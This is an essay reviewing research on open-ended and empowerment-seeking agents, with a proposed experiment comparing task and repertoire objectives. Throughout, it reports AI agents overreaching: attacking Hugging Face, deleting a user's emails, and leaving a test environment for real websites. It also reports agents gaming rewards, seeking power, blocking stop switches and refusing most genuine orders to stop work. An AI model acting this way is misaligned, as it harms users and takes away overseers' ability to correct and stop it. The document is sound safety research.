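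That is a good argument for repeating safety tests. But novelty is part of the definition of open-endedness, so any system that meets the definition is unpredictable, and we still need to know which agents do. An agent with a fixed reward can be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program trained to win at Go, because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players even though its goal never changed. Training on a huge variety of tasks doesn't guarantee open-endedness. Another of their examples, an agent that learned from a space of 25 billion possible task variants, began to run out of novelty after about a month of training.

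AlphaGo also shows that people can predict an agent's score without predicting how it will get that score. Experts could expect it to win without knowing its next move. Safety often depends on the method. The designers of the boat-racing agent could have predicted its high score but didn't foresee how it would get it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were likewise working on an assigned benchmark.

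One of Sheth and colleagues' own examples has the same problem. An OpenClaw agent had been told to ask before acting, but it lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation to save space, and it started deleting the user's emails. This is a good example of how long-running agents can fail unexpectedly, but the agent was pursuing a task at the time.

Their distinction also doesn't match the one between task rewards and repertoire objectives, because a score in bits is itself a fixed reward. In the three-exits world, we could predict where an agent that was scored on its options would go, but we had to know the task to predict where a task-rewarded agent would go. It would be harder to predict what the first agent would do with its options once it had them. Sheth and colleagues' argument applies better to agents that seek novelty, including Voyager, since they have a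 reason to abandon familiar behaviour.

Shao and colleagues' results offer a small test. Absolute Zero, which invented its own problems, became less safe gradually, so someone monitoring it could have seen the trend. A simulated customer-service agent with an assigned job behaved stably for dozens of rounds, until it gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed at round 60. The agent with the assigned job was less predictable, but the two systems were very different and each is only one case.

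### Creativity and control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that open-ended systems are hard to control because designers influence them only indirectly. Someone who writes a task reward tries to describe the result they want, while someone who designs an open-ended search chooses conditions that they hope will produce useful results. Evolution similarly produced human intelligence by selecting for survival and reproduction. Tighter conditions make the results easier to control but may prevent the discoveries the search was meant to produce.

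SkillHarness has a milder form of this problem. Its list of nine abilities makes it easier to predict what the agent will practise, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the list also limits what the agent can discover.

Ecoffet and colleagues give examples of both success and failure in controlling open-ended systems. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused ecological havoc and failed to control it. The paper offers few confident recommendations, but it suggests a way to measure predictability. Researchers could run a system for a while, make several copies, continue each with different random choices, and see how far the copies diverge. Also running this test on agents with assigned tasks would show whether a fixed reward makes the copies diverge less.

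Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful that existing methods for safe exploration and for limiting an agent's impact will carry over to open-ended systems, because they see open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration. Relative reachability should fit better than attainable utility preservation, which penalises gains in power as well as losses. But Hughes and colleagues also describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design", and consider directing one without ending its open-endedness an open problem.

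Designers may have less need to predict which skills an agent will learn if they check each action just before the agent takes it. Zhang and colleagues tested such a check and found that it reduced the rate of unsafe action by 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks, while the agents kept some of their gains on harmless work. Such checks work best when a single action is recognisably harmful, and would be less useful against an agent that gained access gradually through steps that each looked reasonable.

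## Testing the two objectives side by side

Checking each action can help under either objective, but it doesn't show a designer which to choose. To inform that choice, researchers would have to train agents in the same open world under each objective and count what the agents took and damaged. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so what follows is a proposal for one.

A world like Crafter would suit this test because Ji and colleagues have already shown that agents scored on influence learn to gather and build there. The experimenter would need to add a second agent with its own tasks, a locked store of supplies, some plants that never grow back, and a stop switch that the first agent could block.

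### Four groups of agents

- Task agents earn a reward for delivering a named set of tools to a chest.
- Repertoire agents earn an estimate of their potential empowerment at every step.
- Mixed agents earn the task reward plus a small bonus for each bit of empowerment.
- Survival agents earn 1 for every step they stay alive.

The survival agents serve as a control because an agent may stockpile food only to avoid starving. If they gather as much as the repertoire agents, self-preservation probably explains the repertoire agents' gathering.

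The agents should match in everything but the reward, including their observations, discount factor and amount of experience. Ji and colleagues used one policy to gather influence and a second to use it, so the task agents should have the same two-part design. Otherwise a difference in behaviour might come from the design rather than the reward.

Two of the groups need more than one version. Some task agents should get a single order and others a new order after each delivery, since an endless task gives an agent more reason to accumulate resources. Some repertoire agents should be scored only on their inventory and others on everything around them.

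### Equal training and equal ability

Comparing the agents after equal training would show a designer what each objective produces from that training, but it could also make the less capable agents look safer. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven language models as administrators of a Linux system. Grok 4 Fast was the only one with no recorded power-seeking, but it usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns and never completed more than 43% of its tasks. Ability alone doesn't predict power-seeking, though, because Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 75% to 81%, and sought power in only about 1%.

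The researchers should therefore also compare agents of equal ability. They could save copies of each agent throughout training, give every copy the same short practice period on ten unfamiliar tasks, and count how many it learns. They would then compare agents whose copies learned the same number of tasks, using each agent as it was before the practice.

Saving copies during training would also show whether the result depends on when the agents are tested. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 saved versions of one language model, most of them from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They counted answers that showed behaviour such as evading shutdown or hiding misconduct. The rate was 25.0% before preference training and the reinforcement learning that followed it, 46.1% at step 200, and 11.8% at the end.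 Testing only at step 200 would therefore suggest that training had nearly doubled the rate, although the final rate was less than half the original.

The exact figures are uncertain. With 76 test items, the 95% interval is 34% to 58% at the peak and 5% to 20% at the end, and two automatic judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak. Still, the rise and fall is a good reason not to rely on a measurement from a single point in training.

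### What to measure

Azarm and colleagues work out the minimum resources a task requires and count only the excess. Repertoire agents have no task, so the groups need a common standard. This could be the amount used by the successful delivery that used the least, or the amount a typical survival agent carried, whichever is larger. A run could count as overreach if the agent held more than twice that amount, which leaves room for sensible spares, or if it entered the locked store without needing anything there.

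When an agent takes resources also matters. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which studies communities of language-model agents, classifies an attack as self-preservation if the attacker needs the resources to survive, and as power-seeking if it already has enough. Similarly, an agent that takes food while starving should not count as overreaching.

To measure irreversible changes, the researchers could compare the world at the end of a run with a copy in which the agent did nothing, as in SafeLife. They would count only the differences that nobody could undo, such as the loss of plants that never grow back, and leave out any change that every successful delivery requires. The agents' rewards should not include this measure. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that agents rewarded using the test's measure would learn to pass the test without learning to avoid side effects in general.

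To measure resistance to being stopped, the researchers should record whether the agent stops when told to and whether it spends time or materials beforehand on blocking the switch. They should give the stop signal both before and after a delivery, because a task agent has much less to lose afterwards. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any recorded run into a shutdown test, which might make it easier to try the signal at many moments.

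All the agents must have encountered the signal in training, or we can learn little from their reactions. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model appeared to accept interruption when it walked straight onto the tile that shut it down, but it had mistaken the tile for something to collect. Refusals can be misread too. In the SysAdmin tests, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of genuine orders to abandon its work, arguing that they were attempts to trick it. Azarm and colleagues recorded this separately from power-seeking, which seems right, since a refusal can come from suspicion as well as from resistance to stopping.

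The researchers could count the places the second agent can reach and the errands it completes, with and without the first agent present. They should report the first agent's own influence separately, because in Heitzig and Potham's example, the robot with the boxes of switches increased people's power but gained even more power itself.

Another test would help separate power as a means from power as an end. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave language-model agents office-style computing tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut. Two versions of each task permitted the shortcut, but it helped in only one of them. Researchers comparing the two objectives could vary the usefulness of the key to the locked store in the same way, making the store's contents useful for the delivery in half the worlds and useless in the rest. A task agent that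 understood its world would take the key only where it helped, while a repertoire agent would take it in both kinds of world.

### Estimating influence from logs

The researchers could estimate how much influence an agent exerts from records of its behaviour, even if nobody trained it on influence. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner do this for language-model agents in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their method, EELMA, takes from each log what the agent observed, what it did, and what it observed some random time later. It estimates

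influence = average of log₂ [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)]

This is essentially the calculation Myers and colleagues used to reward their assistant, applied to the agent's own actions. EELMA first converts each observation into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. A method that counted different texts would treat the two descriptions as different states.

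Song and colleagues checked the influence estimates in small grid worlds and a disk-stacking puzzle, where they could also calculate influence directly. The estimated and calculated values had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. They then tested four language models on copies of real websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher estimated influence also earned more task reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship.

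Each of these correlations is based on only four models, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. When Song and colleagues pooled the 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. That was higher than for any simpler measure they tried, such as how many different pages an agent visited, but with only 16 points, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

In a safety test, researchers may want to find gaps between influence and task success. The model Qwen2.5-32B did poorly on a copy of Reddit but had a fairly high influence score. In about 40% of its runs, it left the test environment for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as a case where the score fails to track ability, but the score did work as a warning of overreach.

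They also removed the automatic login from one site, so the agent had to find and enter a username and password. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated influence averaged 0.268 bits when it typed valid details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True influence can't be negative, so the second figure is estimation error, but the difference is clear. However, the agent needed to log in to do its job, so a high score shows where an agent gained access without indicating whether it should have.

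The method's estimates can also be too high or too low. On a set of customer-service tasks that the agents nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher because their invalid commands produced varied error messages. In one test with reworded descriptions of the disk puzzle, the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, although the true figure was 0.295. Because EELMA measures only effective empowerment, the researchers would still have to count unused keys and supplies directly.

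They also cannot use an influence score in place of the ability test. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020), Matusch, Ba and Hafner calculated several scores from over two billion recorded steps of play. Their data cover 26 pairings of seven kinds of agent with three Atari games and Minecraft, which they count as 26 agents. The agents included one that pressed buttons at random, one that did nothing, one trained on task reward, and curious agents trained with and without that reward, but none was trained on empowerment.

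| Score | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with similarity to human play |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of screens seen | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gained about the game | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment over one step | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Matusch and colleagues measured similarity to human play as the overlap between the screens that the agent and human players saw, after shrinking each screen to 64 coarse pixels. The correlation between empowerment and task reward varied widely, from 0.61 in one game to zero in Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout, where nearly every button moves the paddle, the random agent had the highest empowerment. An agent can therefore have a lot of influence without being competent, or the reverse, so a comparison has to measure both.

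### How many runs the comparison needs

Suppose overreach happens in 5% of runs under one objective and 10% under the other. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found shortcuts of this general kind in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, so these are plausible rates. The number of independent runs needed for each objective is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

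| Rates to tell apart | Independent runs per objective |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | About 70 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 5% and 7.5% | About 1,470 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,320 |

Comparing every pair among four groups takes six comparisons. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across all six at 5% would raise the figure of 430 to about 670.

A larger problem is that runs of the same trained agent are not independent. If a training run happens to produce an agent that hoards, that agent will hoard in world after world. The 86 cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found were spread unevenly across the ten models. Two models took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, and the other eight in about 2%.

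If researchers test each trained agent in *m* worlds, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same agent, they should divide the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ to get the equivalent number of independent runs. Ji and colleagues trained five agents and tested each in 128 worlds, for a total of 640 runs. If ρ were 0.05, those would be equivalent to only about 87 independent runs.

Testing in more worlds can't make up for having too few trained agents, since at that correlation each agent provides at most as much information as 20 independent runs. The comparison would need at least 22 separate trainings per objective however many worlds are used, and 25 with 128 worlds each. A small pilot could first estimate the correlation, ρ. If 25 trainings aren't feasible, a smaller world with enough trainings would be better than a rich one with five.

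### What the results would mean

| Answer | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Repertoire objectives are more dangerous | At equal ability, repertoire agents overreach more, block the switch more often and take useless keys |
| The choice makes little difference | All rates are close at equal ability, especially when task agents get a stream of orders |
| Repertoire objectives are safer | Repertoire agents cause fewer irreversible changes, even to things they can't use, without taking more or resisting shutdown more |
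| It depends on what the score counts | The safer objective changes when the repertoire score covers the inventory alone or everything nearby |

Failing to find a difference would not establish the second answer. The researchers would need about 900 independent runs per objective to show that two rates of about 5% are within three percentage points of each other. The fourth answer also depends on whose abilities the score measures, so testing it fully would require another group of agents that are rewarded for the second agent's options.

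I expect a mixed result, in which repertoire agents protect some things that task agents break but also hold far more than they need. The researchers should therefore decide before training which measures matter most and publish their predictions.

### How the comparison could mislead

Every objective would look safe in a world without hazards. In *Instrumental Choices*, making the official procedure impossible to complete raised the rate of forbidden shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points. The proposed world should similarly include some deliveries that are impossible without overreaching. The measures also need to be checked. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told a model to acquire privileges and resist termination, their automatic judge flagged all 40 runs. The researchers could train a few agents to hoard and see whether the measures detect the hoarding.

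The choice of score could also decide the result in advance. Ji and colleagues left health out of their score for good reasons. But if a designer keeps removing variables until a repertoire agent behaves well, then compares it with a task agent whose reward nobody has adjusted, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the extra tuning. Designers should put the same effort into adjusting both rewards, and finish before anyone measures harm.

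A task agent that stands still after its delivery will look very safe, particularly if researchers average harm over all its steps. Standing still is a real advantage if people will use the agent for single jobs, but the result is misleading if they will give it another job straight away. Researchers should therefore keep the results for single orders and streams of orders separate.

Good behaviour may also depend on agents having no easy way to cheat. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* used an automatic search to find a reward based on innate drives, then retrained agents on that reward in a world with a free action that reset their needs. Learning collapsed, and the agents did worse than agents trained only on the task. The proposed comparison should include a similar shortcut for each objective. For example, the repertoire agents could have a row of switches connected to nothing,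 and the task agents could have a faulty delivery counter.

Finally, the results might not carry over to language models, which may have learned some scruples from human text. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison, starting every group from the same language model.
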